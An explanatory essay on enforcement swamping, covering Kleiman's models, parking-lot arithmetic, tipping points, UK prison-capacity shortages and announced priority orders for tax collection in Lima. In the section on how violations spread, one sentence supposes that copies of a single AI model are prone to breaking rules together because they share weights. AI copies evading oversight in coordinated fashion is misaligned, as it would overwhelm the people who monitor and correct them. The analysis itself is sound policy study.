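# Enforcement swamping: when violators outnumber the capacity to punish

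## How many violators can overwhelm the power to punish

Enforcement swamping occurs when violations grow faster than an authority's capacity to punish them, so each violator's risk of punishment falls. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Mark Kleiman, the American crime-policy scholar who named the effect, illustrated it with a classroom. When a child in a well-behaved class throws a spitball, the teacher can give him her full attention, and he and his classmates learn that they can't get away with it. In an unruly class, the same teacher is too busy breaking up a fight to deal with the spitball, six other children are acting up, and the class learns that they can get away with almost anything. Both conditions sustain themselves, and the same children with the same teacher could end up in either one, depending on chance events early on.

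Enforcement swamping requires two conditions. First, the teacher can attend to only so many children at once, so each child's risk of punishment falls as misbehaviour increases. Second, the children care about that risk, so they misbehave more when it falls. The first condition is close to arithmetic, but the second is a claim about how people behave and is harder to prove.

### Expected sanction, certainty and severity

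The expected sanction for a violation is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. Kleiman's smallest example has two people, Al and Bob, who feel no shame about breaking the rule and want to pay as little as possible. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish only one violation per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, his expected sanction is the full $15, so he would have done better to comply. If both break it, each has an even chance of being punished, and the expected sanction drops to $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of complying.

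So each wants to do whatever the other does. "Both comply" is an equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody gains by changing behaviour alone, and so is "both violate". If Al has to choose first, he can foresee that Bob will copy him, so he violates, Bob follows, and the authority hands out one punishment every round. With capacity for two punishments it would hand out none, because both would comply. (The same arithmetic with 1,000 commuters and one ticket-writer gives the formal model of swamping.)

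Al's way of reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit to him exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, the chance and size of a punishment look interchangeable, because halving one and doubling the other leaves their product, the expected sanction, unchanged. Becker concluded that, because catching people is expensive, a society whose offenders cared only about this product would do best to catch almost none of them and punish the few it caught very harshly. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

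Offenders do not seem to treat the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable, though. Durlauf and Nagin's review of deterrence research found very substantial evidence that the certainty of punishment deters, and little evidence that making punishment more severe adds much. The US National Academies judged the extra deterrent effect of lengthening already long prison sentences to be "modest at best". Becker could fit this pattern into his theory only by supposing that offenders like risk. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, added that impatient people barely count the later years of a long sentence because they heavily discount the future. Nagin (2017), in *Deterrence*, points to informal social consequences such as censure, which presumably fall on anyone who gets caught, whatever the judge then does.

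The Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment* quotes Nagin's chapter, which argues that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the legal consequence. If that is right, a shortage of police should weaken deterrence more than a shortage of prison cells. But arrests would soon stop frightening people if they never led to any consequence.

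The certainty of punishment may have only a limited effect on whether people obey the law. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites a 1993 study of drug laws by MacCoun in which people's estimates of their risk explained about five per cent of the variation in drug use. Tyler thinks deterrence works, but less well than officials and the public imagine. The figure does not refute swamping, because differences between individuals in ordinary times are an imperfect guide to what happens when everybody's risk collapses at once. But it suggests that many people obey the law for reasons that have little to do with their risk of punishment, and swamping does not change those reasons.

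### The scarcest step

To punish a violation, an authority has to detect it, find and arrest the violator, try the case and carry out the sentence. Enforcement capacity is the largest number of violations that the authority can punish in a given period, and it is set by the step that can handle the fewest cases.

The UK government decided to appoint 20,000 new police officers in England and Wales between 2020 and 2023, but Owers (2025), in *Independent Review of Prison Capacity*, found that it had not properly planned for the defendants and prisoners that would eventually result. At one point in 2024 the men's prisons had fewer than 100 free places. Under a contingency plan named Operation Early Dawn, officials met at 5:30 in the morning to count cells, and people in police custody went before a court only if a cell was certain to be available afterwards. In May 2024 The Independent relayed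 a report that police chiefs had been advised to consider halting "non-priority arrests" and pausing operations likely to lead to many arrests. That August, after far-right disorder sent hundreds more people into northern prisons, the government reactivated Early Dawn (UK government, *Process activated to manage prisoner movements*). If prisons overflowed, the extra officers would add very little capacity to punish. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Annual Statement on Prison Capacity* (2025), courts would then suspend trials and police would have to stop making arrests.

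The sociologist Henry Pontell had described the same kind of bottleneck decades earlier in *Deterrence and System Capacity* (1979). He argued that if a county funds its police ahead of its prosecutors, cases pile up in the courts and punishment becomes less certain. In his data on California counties from 1966 to 1974, heavier caseloads went with less certain and milder punishment.

Owers traced the English shortage largely to greater use of custody, longer sentences, more recalls of released prisoners and a backlog of people awaiting trial, so growth in the number of offenders was not the main cause. The average custodial sentence for the more serious class of offences rose from 14.7 months in 2001 to 22.2 months in the year to September 2024. If time served rises in proportion, the same number of cells can take in about a third fewer people each year.

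An identity in an earlier paper shows why severity has this effect. Nagin, in *Crime Rates, Sanction Levels, and Constraints on Prison Population*, wrote in 1978 that when conditions are steady the number of prisoners, *I*, is

*I* = *C* × *P* × *T*

where *C* is the number of crimes per year, *P* the chance that a crime leads to prison and *T* the average time served in years. Take Nagin's figures: 100 crimes per 100,000 people, a one-in-ten chance of prison and terms of one year fill 10 places per 100,000. Now suppose that there are only ever 10 places. If crimes double to 200, the chance of prison has to fall to one in twenty. If crimes stay at 100 and terms double to two years, the chance falls to one in twenty just the same. Long sentences and numerous offenders draw on the same stock of cells. Kleiman (2009), in *When Brute Force Fails*, the book that grew out of his report, made a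 related point about time: the harsher the sentence, the more legal process it requires, and so the later it comes.

The early releases in England made the opposite trade, giving up some severity so that courts could keep sending people to prison. From October 2023 ministers let some prisoners out 18 days early, then 35, then 70, and in late 2024 a new government cut the share of most standard sentences served in custody from 50 to 40 per cent. This relieved the shortage of prison places only for a time. Rowland wrote in *The government must focus on public protection* (2026) that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had paused further planned releases in September and had months before places ran out again.

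It is usually fair to treat capacity as fixed in the short run. Nagin noted that imprisonment rates had stayed roughly level in the United States from 1930 to 1970, in Canada from 1880 to 1959 and in Norway from 1880 to 1964, and suspected that each country would tolerate only so many prisoners. But the number of people behind bars in the United States then rose from about 300,000 in the mid-1970s to 2.3 million by the time of Kleiman's book. Even when capacity grows, swamping can occur if capacity lags behind violations for long enough that people notice.

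### How one violation can lead to others

When many people break a rule together, each violation sometimes makes the next one safer. Violations use up the capacity to punish, everyone else's risk falls, and some of those who were hesitating join in. Kleiman compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers, and calls this the logical underpinning of a riot. This effect, which we can call the capacity route, depends on people perceiving that their risk has fallen. Kleiman stresses that a threat deters nobody if nobody perceives it, and the same reasoning applies to a fall in risk.

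A violation can also spread by example, even if the authority's capacity doesn't change. A person who sees others breaking a rule may decide that it no longer applies in practice, or that people like her don't bother with it. Her threshold is the number of others she needs to see breaking the rule before she does so herself, an idea that is most useful for explaining the crowds of East Germany in 1989. In practice the effects of example and capacity can be hard to separate, because people who see violations also learn something about the risk of punishment. Kleiman suggests that burglars might read disorder in a neighbourhood as a sign that it is a fairly safe place to commit a serious crime.

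The remaining possibility is that the violations share a cause but do not influence one another. Nagin's 1978 paper describes how property crime rose dramatically in occupied Denmark when the German army put the Danish police out of action for nine months. Thieves did not need one another's example or protection, because the absence of police gave each of them reason enough to steal. Correlated violation is violation by many actors together because they share a cause. Copies of a single AI model are prone to it because they run on the same trained weights.

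These routes respond to different remedies. If capacity grows in step with violations, the risk of punishment doesn't fall and the capacity route closes, but people still see the bad example. Cleaning up the evidence of violations removes the example but doesn't relieve an overstretched court. Where violations only share a cause, stopping half of the violators doesn't change how ready the other half are to offend, although a large enough burst of these violations can also swamp the authority and open the capacity route. The routes are the basis for comparing the ten cases that follow, and a case may involve more than one.

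Denmark also shows the difference between swamping and weak enforcement in general. With the police gone, a thief's risk was low however many others were stealing. Under swamping, the risk depends on how many others are breaking the rules. A teacher who has lost control of the class could still deal with any one child if the rest sat down. The test is whether a lone violator would be punished. If he would get away with it, the authority is simply weak and needs permanently greater capacity. If he would certainly be punished, a temporary surge may be enough. Even the existing capacity may be enough if the authority concentrates it on one group until that group complies, then moves to the next, which Kleiman called dynamic concentration.

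### From overload to swamping

Becker's essay already contained the elements of enforcement swamping. He measured police and court activity by the number of offences that end in conviction, *A* = *pO*, where *p* is the chance of conviction and *O* is the number of offences. If *A* is fixed, *p* must fall as *O* rises. But Becker let *A* vary and treated *p* as something the authority chooses, so in his model a rise in offences raised the cost of keeping *p* constant.

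Criminologists in the 1970s were less inclined to assume that anyone would pay for the extra enforcement that more crime requires. Geerken and Gove (1977), in *Deterrence, Overload, and Incapacitation*, discussed overload alongside deterrence as an explanation for why places with more crime tend to have less certain punishment. Nagin's 1978 paper stated a "resource overload hypothesis", which holds that if police, prosecutors and judges are held fixed, more crime leads to more convictions in total but a smaller chance of conviction for each crime. *The Effects of the Criminal Justice System on the Control of Crime* reports that in New York, a criminal's risk of punishment per crime fell about tenfold over twenty years while violent crime rose.

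Nagin, however, saw overload as a reason to doubt deterrence. Dozens of studies had found that crime is higher where punishment is less likely, and many readers took this as proof that punishment deters. Nagin replied that the association would appear even if punishment deterred nobody, because crime clogs the courts and makes punishment less likely. He thought this was the more natural reading of the figures for imprisonment.

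Kleiman combined the two explanations into a loop in which crime lowers the risk of punishment and the lower risk brings more crime. He named enforcement swamping in a 1993 paper. In the same year, *Modeling the response of illicit drug markets to local enforcement (1993)* reached a similar result for drug dealing. In its model, police could control dealing only with resources above a certain threshold, and dealing could return quickly after a crackdown. In a 2005 report and a 2009 book, Kleiman brought the idea to a wider audience and made it the basis of a programme to reduce both crime and the number of prisoners.

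Nagin's problem also applies to this loop. Kleiman's theory predicts that a city can have high crime and a low risk of punishment, but the same pattern would appear if crime overloaded enforcement and the risk of punishment had no effect on crime. If crime and risk each depend on the other, the city's statistics record only the levels at which the two have settled, and we can't tell from those levels which is driving the other. Finding out requires a change in enforcement that was not itself caused by a change in crime.

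## A parking lot with 1,000 commuters and 100 tickets a day

We need to know what the theory predicts before we can use a change in enforcement to test it. The simplest example for working this out is an imaginary parking lot in Kleiman's 2005 report. Every day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and leaving their cars in an area meant for shoppers, where anyone who stays longer than four hours risks a $30 ticket. One officer patrols the area and can write at most 100 tickets a day. The commuters know the odds, have no scruples about parking illegally and want to pay as little as possible.

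Suppose all 1,000 commuters park illegally. Each has a one in ten chance of a ticket, so the expected fine is $3, and a commuter who paid $10 to park legally would spend $7 a day more than that. If all 1,000 park legally instead, anyone who parks in the shoppers' area alone is certain to get a ticket, which costs $20 more than parking legally. Nobody gains by changing behaviour alone in either case, so both are equilibria. Kleiman calls the first Boston and the second Minneapolis.

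Between these extremes, if *n* commuters park illegally and *n* is at least 100, the expected fine is $3,000 divided by *n*.

| Illegal parkers | Chance of a ticket | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100% | $30 | Legal |
| 200 | 50% | $15 | Legal |
| 300 | 33% | $10 | No difference |
| 400 | 25% | $7.50 | Illegal |
| 1,000 | 10% | $3 | Illegal |

The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers. With 290, the expected fine is $10.34, so some of them switch to the pay lot, which raises the risk for those who stay. With 310, it is $9.68, which gives legal parkers a reason to park illegally too. Kleiman compares the state at 300 to a coin balanced on its edge. It is not strictly a third equilibrium, because a legal parker who joined the 300 would face an expected fine of $9.97, three cents less than the price of the pay lot.

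### Four officers, or ten

A second officer doubles the expected fine in the Boston lot to $6, and a third raises it to $9, but neither changes anybody's behaviour. A fourth raises it to $12, so parking illegally now costs more on average than paying, even if everyone does it. If 200 commuters notice this and start to pay, the other 800 each have a 50% chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $15, which makes the advantage of paying easier to notice. Commuters keep switching until nobody parks illegally. One officer is then enough to keep it that way, and the other three can move to the next lot.

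One officer writes 100 tickets a day indefinitely, two write 200 and three write 300. Four officers write 400 on the first day and none once the commuters have adjusted. This is the simplest reason more capacity can mean less punishment. A cautious trial can therefore mislead. A city that tried two extra officers would triple the number of tickets, find the lot as full as before and reasonably conclude that enforcement doesn't work. Higher fines are also all-or-nothing. With one officer, violations don't fall until the fine passes $100.

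How long the four officers must stay depends on how quickly commuters notice that tickets have become more likely. Kleiman thinks this could take weeks or months, and that ten officers, who can ticket every car, might need only one week. A commuter used to one chance in ten will ignore a single ticket, but at the old odds he would get three in a row only once in a thousand times, so three in a row will make him suspect that something has changed. Ten officers could impose $30,000 in fines on the first day, against $12,000 for four. They may still be cheaper overall, since ten officers working a five-day week use the same labour as four officers working for twelve and a half days.

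Kleiman would also warn the commuters in advance. If the city hands out flyers the day before the crackdown and nobody believes them, it has lost only the cost of printing, and people will be readier to believe the next warning. If 90 per cent believe them, the original officer can ticket everyone else, so the city needs no extra officers. Slightly more than 70 per cent would be enough, because once fewer than 300 illegal parkers remained, they would stop too without extra enforcement.

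Kleiman objects to printing the flyers without sending the officers, because an empty threat makes later threats less credible, including those of other agencies. Whether a threat is empty depends partly on how many people believe it. If the city can ticket only 10 per cent of illegally parked cars, announcing that every illegal parker will get a ticket is a bluff. It may not be one if the city can ticket 70 per cent and the announcement is likely to deter the other 30 per cent.

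### One officer, starting from the front

A city that can't afford a second officer can still clear the lot if its one officer starts at the front every morning and works backwards. If all 1,000 commuters park illegally and have the same chance of getting one of the 100 tickets, the expected fine is at most $3. But when the officer starts at the front, the owners of the first 100 cars are certain to pay $30, so they would do better to pay $10. If 20 of them do, leaving the first 20 spaces empty, the officer's 100 tickets reach back to space 120. Each commuter who gives up exposes another one further back to a certain fine, and this continues until the lot is clear.

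This is a pure case of dynamic concentration, and it works only if the officer keeps starting at the front. A commuter who gave up in the first week knows that he would again be first in line for a ticket if he came back, so he is still deterred even though the officer now spends the day 500 spaces away. If the officer stopped checking the front rows after clearing them, their former occupants could return. The officer has to work this way only until fewer than 300 cars remain, because tickets handed out at random would then clear the rest.

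Other orders would work as well, such as starting with the lowest licence plate numbers, provided that commuters can tell where they stand in the order. (The general proof is in the discussion of property tax in Lima.) Commuters could learn a secret order only slowly, from the tickets. Four officers could use the same method to speed up their work. If they post a sign saying that every car in the first 400 spaces will get a ticket, and commuters keep out of those spaces, at most 600 cars remain in the others, and each faces at least a two in three risk of a ticket.

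The drawback of concentrating enforcement is that two commuters who commit the same offence on the same day face very different risks of a ticket. Concentration is unusually easy in a parking lot because every violation is in plain view. Kleiman mentions drunk driving as a harder case. The police would have to keep stopping cars to find the few drunk drivers left, so keeping violations low would still be expensive.

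### When does an equilibrium tip?

The parking lot is a special case of a model with two relationships. Let *v* be the share of people who violate the rule, *c* the enforcement capacity per head (0.1 in the lot) and *p* the chance that a violator gets punished. If capacity is large enough, the authority punishes every violation. Otherwise it spreads its capacity evenly over the violations, so

*p* = min(1, *c*/*v*)

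People in turn respond to the risk:

*v* = *g*(*p*)

where *g* falls, or at least does not rise, as *p* increases. The system is in equilibrium when both equations hold.

Whether an equilibrium with *p* below 1 is stable depends on how strongly people respond to risk. Let *e* be the size of the elasticity of violation to risk, which is the percentage by which violation falls when the risk rises by one per cent. Assume that people react to the risk in the previous round, and suppose that violation rises one per cent above equilibrium. Because *p* = *c*/*v*, the risk falls by about one per cent, so violation in the next round is *e* per cent above equilibrium. The risk is then *e* per cent below equilibrium, so violation in the round after that is *e*² per cent above it, then *e*³ per cent. The disturbance dies away if *e* is less than 1, so the equilibrium is stable, but it grows if *e* is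 greater than 1, which makes the equilibrium an unstable tipping point. Where the authority punishes every violation and has capacity to spare, a small increase in violation doesn't change the risk, so that equilibrium is stable whatever *e* is.

The same loop determines what extra capacity does at a stable equilibrium. A one per cent increase in capacity raises the risk by one per cent, and violation falls by *e* per cent. But fewer violations mean that the same capacity goes further, so the risk rises by another *e* per cent and violation falls by another *e*² per cent. The total fall is

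*e* + *e*² + *e*³ + … = *e*/(1 − *e*)

so violation responds to capacity with an elasticity of −*e*/(1 − *e*). Logarithms give the same answer in two lines. From *p* = *c*/*v* we get d ln *p* = d ln *c* − d ln *v*, and from the definition of *e*, d ln *v* = −*e* d ln *p*. Substituting the first into the second and rearranging,

d ln *v* / d ln *c* = −*e*/(1 − *e*)

If *e* is 0.2, a one per cent increase in capacity reduces violation by 0.25 per cent, and the loop has added very little. If *e* is 0.5 the reduction is one per cent, and if *e* is 0.8 it is four per cent. So swamping could be a minor effect or the dominant fact about crime in a city, depending on the value of *e*, which can only be estimated from data. The measured elasticities are given with the evidence on police numbers and the English riots.

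The formula also shows why the second and third officers deterred no one. When all 1,000 commuters are parking illegally and a small change in risk moves none of them, *e* is zero and so is the effect of capacity. The entire response occurs when the expected fine passes $10.

The condition can also be expressed in terms of the amount of punishment. To hold the risk at *p*, the authority has to punish a fraction *p* × *g*(*p*) of the population. As *p* rises, this fraction increases while *e* is below 1 and decreases once *e* is above 1. If people respond weakly to low risks and strongly to high ones, it traces what Kleiman describes as an inverted U, with very lenient and very strict regimes punishing few people and moderate ones punishing the most. Equilibria with *p* below 1 occur where the height of this curve equals the available capacity. They are stable where the curve is rising and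 are tipping points where it is falling. To eliminate the high-violation equilibrium, the authority needs more capacity than the peak of the curve, which in the parking lot is 333 tickets a day.

While an authority is using all its capacity, the amount of punishment equals that capacity, so adding capacity increases punishment even if violations are falling. Punishment declines only after the system tips into a state where some capacity is unused. An authority that expands a little every year but never reaches that tipping point punishes more each year and gains little compliance.

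### Offenders who learn from experience

Kleiman developed the model with Beau Kilmer in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose abstract appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). They used game theory and Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with random draws. They found that if potential offenders are "sufficiently deterrable", a higher chance of punishment can reduce the total punishment inflicted by tipping the system from high violation to low. Concentrating sanctions instead of enforcing at random reduces the punishment needed to tip the system, and warnings reduce it further.

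The simulation in Kleiman's 2009 book drops the assumption that offenders calculate. According to samil's *Crime - punishment simulator*, a program for experimenting with the model, a probation officer supervises people who sometimes break the rules, and the officer can punish at most eight of them a week. Each probationer starts with a random probability of violating on a given day. That probability rises every time he gets away with a violation and falls every time the officer punishes him for one.

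These probationers do not need to predict what the others will do. If eight or fewer violate in a week, the officer can punish all of them, and they become less likely to violate again. If 40 violate, at least 32 escape punishment and become more likely to violate again. If an escape raises the probability of violating by as much as a punishment lowers it, the tipping point is 16 violators a week, with eight punished and eight not. Above that number, the group as a whole becomes more likely to violate. The tipping point therefore does not require people to calculate their chances of being punished, but it does require punishment to make them less likely to violate, which is an assumption built into the simulation.

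### Other routes to two equilibria

Several economists have built models in which the same bottleneck produces two or more equilibria. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, call this result standard congestion and cite a 1997 model by Schrag and Scotchmer among the earlier examples. Bond and Hagerty's own model has two people and an authority that can punish only one of them, much like the example of Al and Bob. The authority sees only imperfect signals of what each person has done and investigates whoever looks worse.

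If the penalty is *S* and both people offend, each has an even chance of punishment, so crime can sustain itself whenever the gain from it is at least *S*/2. If only one offends, the authority investigates him with probability *q*, so compliance can sustain itself as long as the gain is no more than *qS*. Between the two limits, either outcome is possible. Al and Bob save $10 by violating and face a $15 penalty, which puts them inside the range of $7.50 to $15 that applies with perfect signals. If the authority picked the right person only four times in five, the top of the range would fall to $12. Kleiman's ticket-writer never visits a legally parked car, but an authority that sometimes investigates the wrong person will find compliance harder to sustain.

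Bond and Hagerty mainly studied whether moderate crimes should carry lighter penalties than severe ones, and found that the answer depends on the equilibrium. In a crime wave, some lighter penalty for the moderate crime always does more good than harm, because it gives severe offenders a reason to switch to it. When crime is low, the lighter penalty often does more harm than good, because it mostly tempts people who would otherwise commit no crime. They also show that more enforcement resources may worsen crime. That can't happen in the parking lot, where an extra officer never lowers anyone's risk of a ticket, so Kleiman's claims about capacity may not hold in every setting with a bottleneck.

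Freeman, Grogger and Sonstelie used a similar idea to explain why crime gathers in certain neighbourhoods. As McMillon, Simon and Morenoff (2014) summarise it in *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime*, crime concentrates where the reward multiplied by the chance of avoiding arrest exceeds what the offender could earn otherwise. Two parking lots with one officer each show how congestion can produce this. If 400 commuters park illegally in equal numbers in both lots, each faces an expected fine of $15 and ought to stop. If all 400 crowd into one lot, the expected fine there is $7.50, so they carry on while the officer in the other lot has nothing to do. Moving the idle officer across brings the expected fine back to $15. An authority that divides its staff equally between places therefore gives offenders a reason to cluster.

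In Raaj Sah's *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1991), people judge their risk of punishment by what has happened to the people around them. If many of a person's acquaintances have offended and got away with it, that person will think the risk is low, so past crime leads to future crime. Crime in a swamped neighbourhood can therefore stay high for some time after the police have regained enough capacity to stop it.

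McMillon and colleagues modeled crime without a limit on enforcement capacity. They adapted models of infectious disease, in which contact with criminally active people draws others into crime, and found a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium with a tipping point between them. In their equations, the size of the criminally active population depends more on how quickly people give up crime than on how quickly the authorities lock them up. So a city's shift from one level of crime to another is not necessarily the result of swamping. Four officers would clear Kleiman's lot of violators, but if the commuters were copying one another, the best approach might be to persuade a few of them to stop.

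### Commuters who differ

The least realistic assumption in the parking lot example is that all commuters are identical. Suppose instead that the saving from parking illegally is spread evenly across commuters between $0 and $20, so the average is still $10. With one officer, illegal parking now settles at about 816 cars, because commuters who would save less than the expected fine pay to park. The tipping point is about 184 cars, and zero illegal parking is still a stable equilibrium.

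With a second officer, the expected fine at 1,000 illegal parkers is $6, so the 300 commuters with less than $6 to gain give up. That raises the expected fine for the remaining 700 to $8.57, and more give up. If everyone reacts to the previous round's risk, the number of illegal parkers goes 1,000, 700, 571, 475, 368, 186, 0. The commuters with the least to gain stop first, and each one who stops raises the risk for the rest. Two officers are therefore enough to end illegal parking, compared with four when all the commuters were identical.

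But a wider spread can remove the tipping point. Suppose the saving runs from $0 to $60. Half of the commuters now gain more than $30 and will park illegally even if a ticket is certain. The elasticity *e* stays below 1 at every risk below certainty, so each capacity has only one equilibrium, and dynamic concentration cannot tip the lot into a better one. Extra officers reduce illegal parking gradually, and even with enough of them to ticket every violator, the city would keep writing 500 tickets a day indefinitely. This seriously limits Kleiman's promise of less crime with less punishment, which holds only where the punishment would deter nearly everyone if it were certain.

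### Commuters who misjudge the odds

The equations assume that people respond to the true risk, but in reality they respond to the risk they perceive. So *e* is the elasticity of perceived risk to true risk multiplied by the elasticity of behaviour to perceived risk. If behaviour has an elasticity of 1.5 to perceived risk, but a 1 per cent change in true risk shifts perceived risk by only 0.5 per cent, then *e* is 0.75 rather than 1.5, and what would have been a tipping point is a stable equilibrium.

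Perceptions of the risk of getting caught seem to change slowly. Barnes et al. (2024) used data on 985 New Zealanders between the ages of 18 and 38, and concluded that people form their view of this risk early in life and that, across the population, it is stable from adolescence into adulthood. Individuals revise it when their circumstances change. A compliant population may therefore not notice for a while that its police are overwhelmed, which gives the police time to respond. But a population that has learned to expect impunity may not notice a crackdown either.

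Burglary in the United States shows how far behaviour can stray from the odds. Kleiman divided the time burglars spent behind bars in 2001 by the number of burglaries and got an average of 36 days per burglary. He put the average takings at between $250 and $300, or less than $10 per day of confinement, which few people would accept if offered it outright. One explanation is that burglars' shared beliefs about the risk are out of date. The expected punishment was six days in 1975, and people in the neighbourhood hear more about successes than failures, because burglars prefer to talk about their successes and those who failed are in prison. Another explanation is that most people think themselves luckier and more skilful than average.

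The same figures show a little swamping in reverse. Expected punishment per burglary rose sixfold while the burglary rate halved, so total time served for burglary rose only about threefold per head of population. The remaining doubling came from spreading that time over fewer burglaries. These figures do not establish whether the higher expected punishment caused the fall in burglary.

Kleiman also cites experiments in which people treated a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a thousand as though both were close to one in a hundred. A commuter who did this would treat the $3 expected fine in the Boston lot as if it were 30 cents, and might not notice if the risk rose from one in ten to two in ten. This strengthens the case for making punishment certain in a small area rather than slightly more likely everywhere. It also means a sound policy may look like a failure at first, because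 the authority will punish more people until they adjust to the new odds.

### Commuters with a conscience

Kleiman assumes that nobody minds breaking the rule. Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 commuters would never park illegally. The Boston equilibrium still exists, but with 500 illegally parked cars and an expected fine of $6, and two officers are now enough to end it. If more than 700 commuters would never park illegally, the rest can't push the expected fine below $10, so one officer is enough to prevent swamping.

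So each commuter who pays on principle raises the risk of a ticket for those who don't pay. Tyler argues that some other ways of securing compliance are at least as powerful as deterrence, and cheaper. Near the tipping point, they would also strengthen deterrence. If an appeal to conscience persuaded 100 commuters to pay, the higher risk of a ticket would frighten some of the others. But if people feel bound to pay only because others do, their sense of obligation may fail just as deterrence does. A count of conscientious commuters made while most people pay would then overstate how safe the lot is from a collapse in compliance.

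### Capacity that follows crime

The parking lot example also fixes the number of tickets. Suppose instead that the authority adds capacity as violation grows, by *a* per cent for every one per cent. The risk falls by only 1 − *a* per cent, and each round multiplies the disturbance by *e*(1 − *a*). The equilibrium tips only if *e* is greater than 1/(1 − *a*). If capacity grows half as fast as violation, the threshold for *e* rises from 1 to 2, and if capacity grows just as fast, there is no swamping. Kleiman answers that resources generally don't keep pace, and Bond and Hagerty point out that tax agencies and police forces can't hire at short notice.

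A police force of fixed size can also move its officers as crime moves. Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, simulated police who move towards burglaries using delayed information. The delay can make a stable level of crime oscillate endlessly, with hotspots that move, split and merge. In the model, timely information did more to stabilise crime than the density of police. In the Chicago data that prompted the work, burglary hotspots shifted between the third and fourth quarters of 2025 while staffing barely changed.

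A different problem arises if the authority reacts to the threat of punishment as well as to crime. In game theory, inspectors expect harsher penalties to deter people and so inspect less, which leaves the crime rate unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested this prediction in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* and concluded that punishment does deter crime, because real people don't reason that far ahead. But the temptation to inspect less exists in the Minneapolis lot, where the officer hardly ever writes a ticket. A city that looked only at tickets issued might abolish the post, and commuters would eventually notice that nobody was checking.

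### If all the commuters agree

Kleiman points out that commuters in the compliant lot could swamp the system again if they all arranged to park illegally on the same day. Once the extra officers have left, the one who remains can ticket at most a tenth of them. Even 301 violators would be enough, since they would bring the expected fine just below $10.

He thinks this is rare. Where offenders do cluster, their coordination is usually tacit or even unconscious. Unless the commuters "hold a meeting or form a conspiracy", they will test the new regime one by one, and each will get a ticket. The arithmetic is consistent with his view as long as the commuters act independently. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking the rule on any given day, about 50 will do so. The number will hardly ever fall outside 30 to 70, and the chance of it reaching 300 is effectively zero.

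The caveat is more worrying than Kleiman's brief treatment suggests, for two reasons. First, an agreement to violate would enforce itself. Members of a price-fixing cartel are tempted to cheat on one another, but a commuter who expects the other 999 to park illegally saves $7 by doing the same. The organisers only have to convince commuters that the others will violate, and don't need a way to punish those who back out. Second, a single day of mass violation may be enough to keep the lot in the Boston equilibrium, if commuters judge the next day's risk by what they have just seen.

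The second is that people can act together without arranging it. If the payment machine breaks down, or a rumour spreads that the officer is ill, several hundred commuters may each decide alone to risk a ticket, and the officer faces as many cars as if they had conspired. Kleiman's reassurance applies when commuters test the system independently, but here their decisions would be correlated. An officer known to start from the front has a better defence than one who writes tickets at random, because in any rush the owners of the first 100 cars can still expect to pay $30 and would gain $20 by leaving.

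## Announcing who will be pursued first for property tax in Lima

An officer who always starts at the front can clear an imaginary parking lot because every driver knows when his turn will come. A tax office can similarly use a list to announce whom it will pursue first. In 2021 Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima in Peru, tried this on half of the 13,432 people who had missed a property tax deadline. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) sets out the theory behind the trial and its results.

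Under an announced priority order, the authority ranks violators by who it will punish first and tells them their ranks. Suppose 1,000 people each owe $100 and the city can seize the money from at most 100 of them. Anyone can settle in advance for $90. The city can't fine the people it pursues, so they pay only $10 more than if they had settled.

If the city pursues refusers at random, there are two equilibria, as in the parking lot. Either everyone pays, or everyone refuses because it isn't worth paying $90 to avoid a one in ten chance of losing $100. Bassetto and Phelan, whom Kapon and colleagues cite, call mass refusal of this kind a tax riot.

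Now suppose the city numbers the taxpayers from 1 to 1,000, tells each of them his number and promises to pursue refusers in that order. Taxpayers 1 to 100 will lose $100 if they refuse, whatever anyone else does, so they pay. Taxpayers 101 to 200 can work out that the first hundred will pay, leaving the city's whole capacity free for the next hundred, so they pay too. The same reasoning applies to taxpayers 201 to 300, and after ten rounds it covers everyone.

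The general proof requires capacity for only one seizure. Number 1 is certain to lose his money if he refuses, so he pays. Suppose that everyone from number 1 to number *k* pays. If number *k* + 1 refuses, he is the first refuser on the list and the city will pursue him, so he pays too. By induction everybody pays, however long the list is. No one's decision depends on what people further down the list do, so mass refusal can't sustain itself. Each taxpayer must know his own number, and it must be common knowledge that they all do, but they don't have to know one another's numbers.

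Economists call this a divide-and-conquer mechanism. It gives some members of a group a reason to comply whatever the rest do, and their compliance then gives the next members a reason. Leniency can work the same way as threats. In the *Ordered Leniency* experiments, people who had jointly caused harm could get a lighter sanction by reporting it early, and they hurried to do so.

Taxpayers could defeat the list by making a deal. If the first hundred refused to pay, the city would have no capacity left to pursue the other 900. The hundred would lose $10,000 in total, but if all 1,000 taxpayers shared the loss, each would lose $10, compared with $90 for paying. Unlike a pact to swamp random enforcement, this deal isn't self-enforcing, because somebody has to find the people at the top of the list and compensate them. In an earlier paper, *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*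 (2022), the same economists, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, suggest making this harder by telling each person only his own rank.

### People who can't pay

Taxpayers who can't pay use up the city's capacity for seizures. Suppose the city can make 100 seizures, and one in five of its 1,000 taxpayers has no money to spare. Of the first 100 people on the list, 80 pay and the city uses 20 seizures on the rest. It has 80 seizures left, so only the next 80 people face a certain loss. Sixteen of them can't pay, which leaves 64 seizures, and so on. The threat reaches 100 + 80 + 64 + … = 500 people, of whom 400 pay. The other 500 know that the city will never get to them. In general, the threat reaches a share *c*/*q* of the list, where *c* is the number of seizures the city can make per taxpayer and *q* is the share of taxpayers who can't pay.

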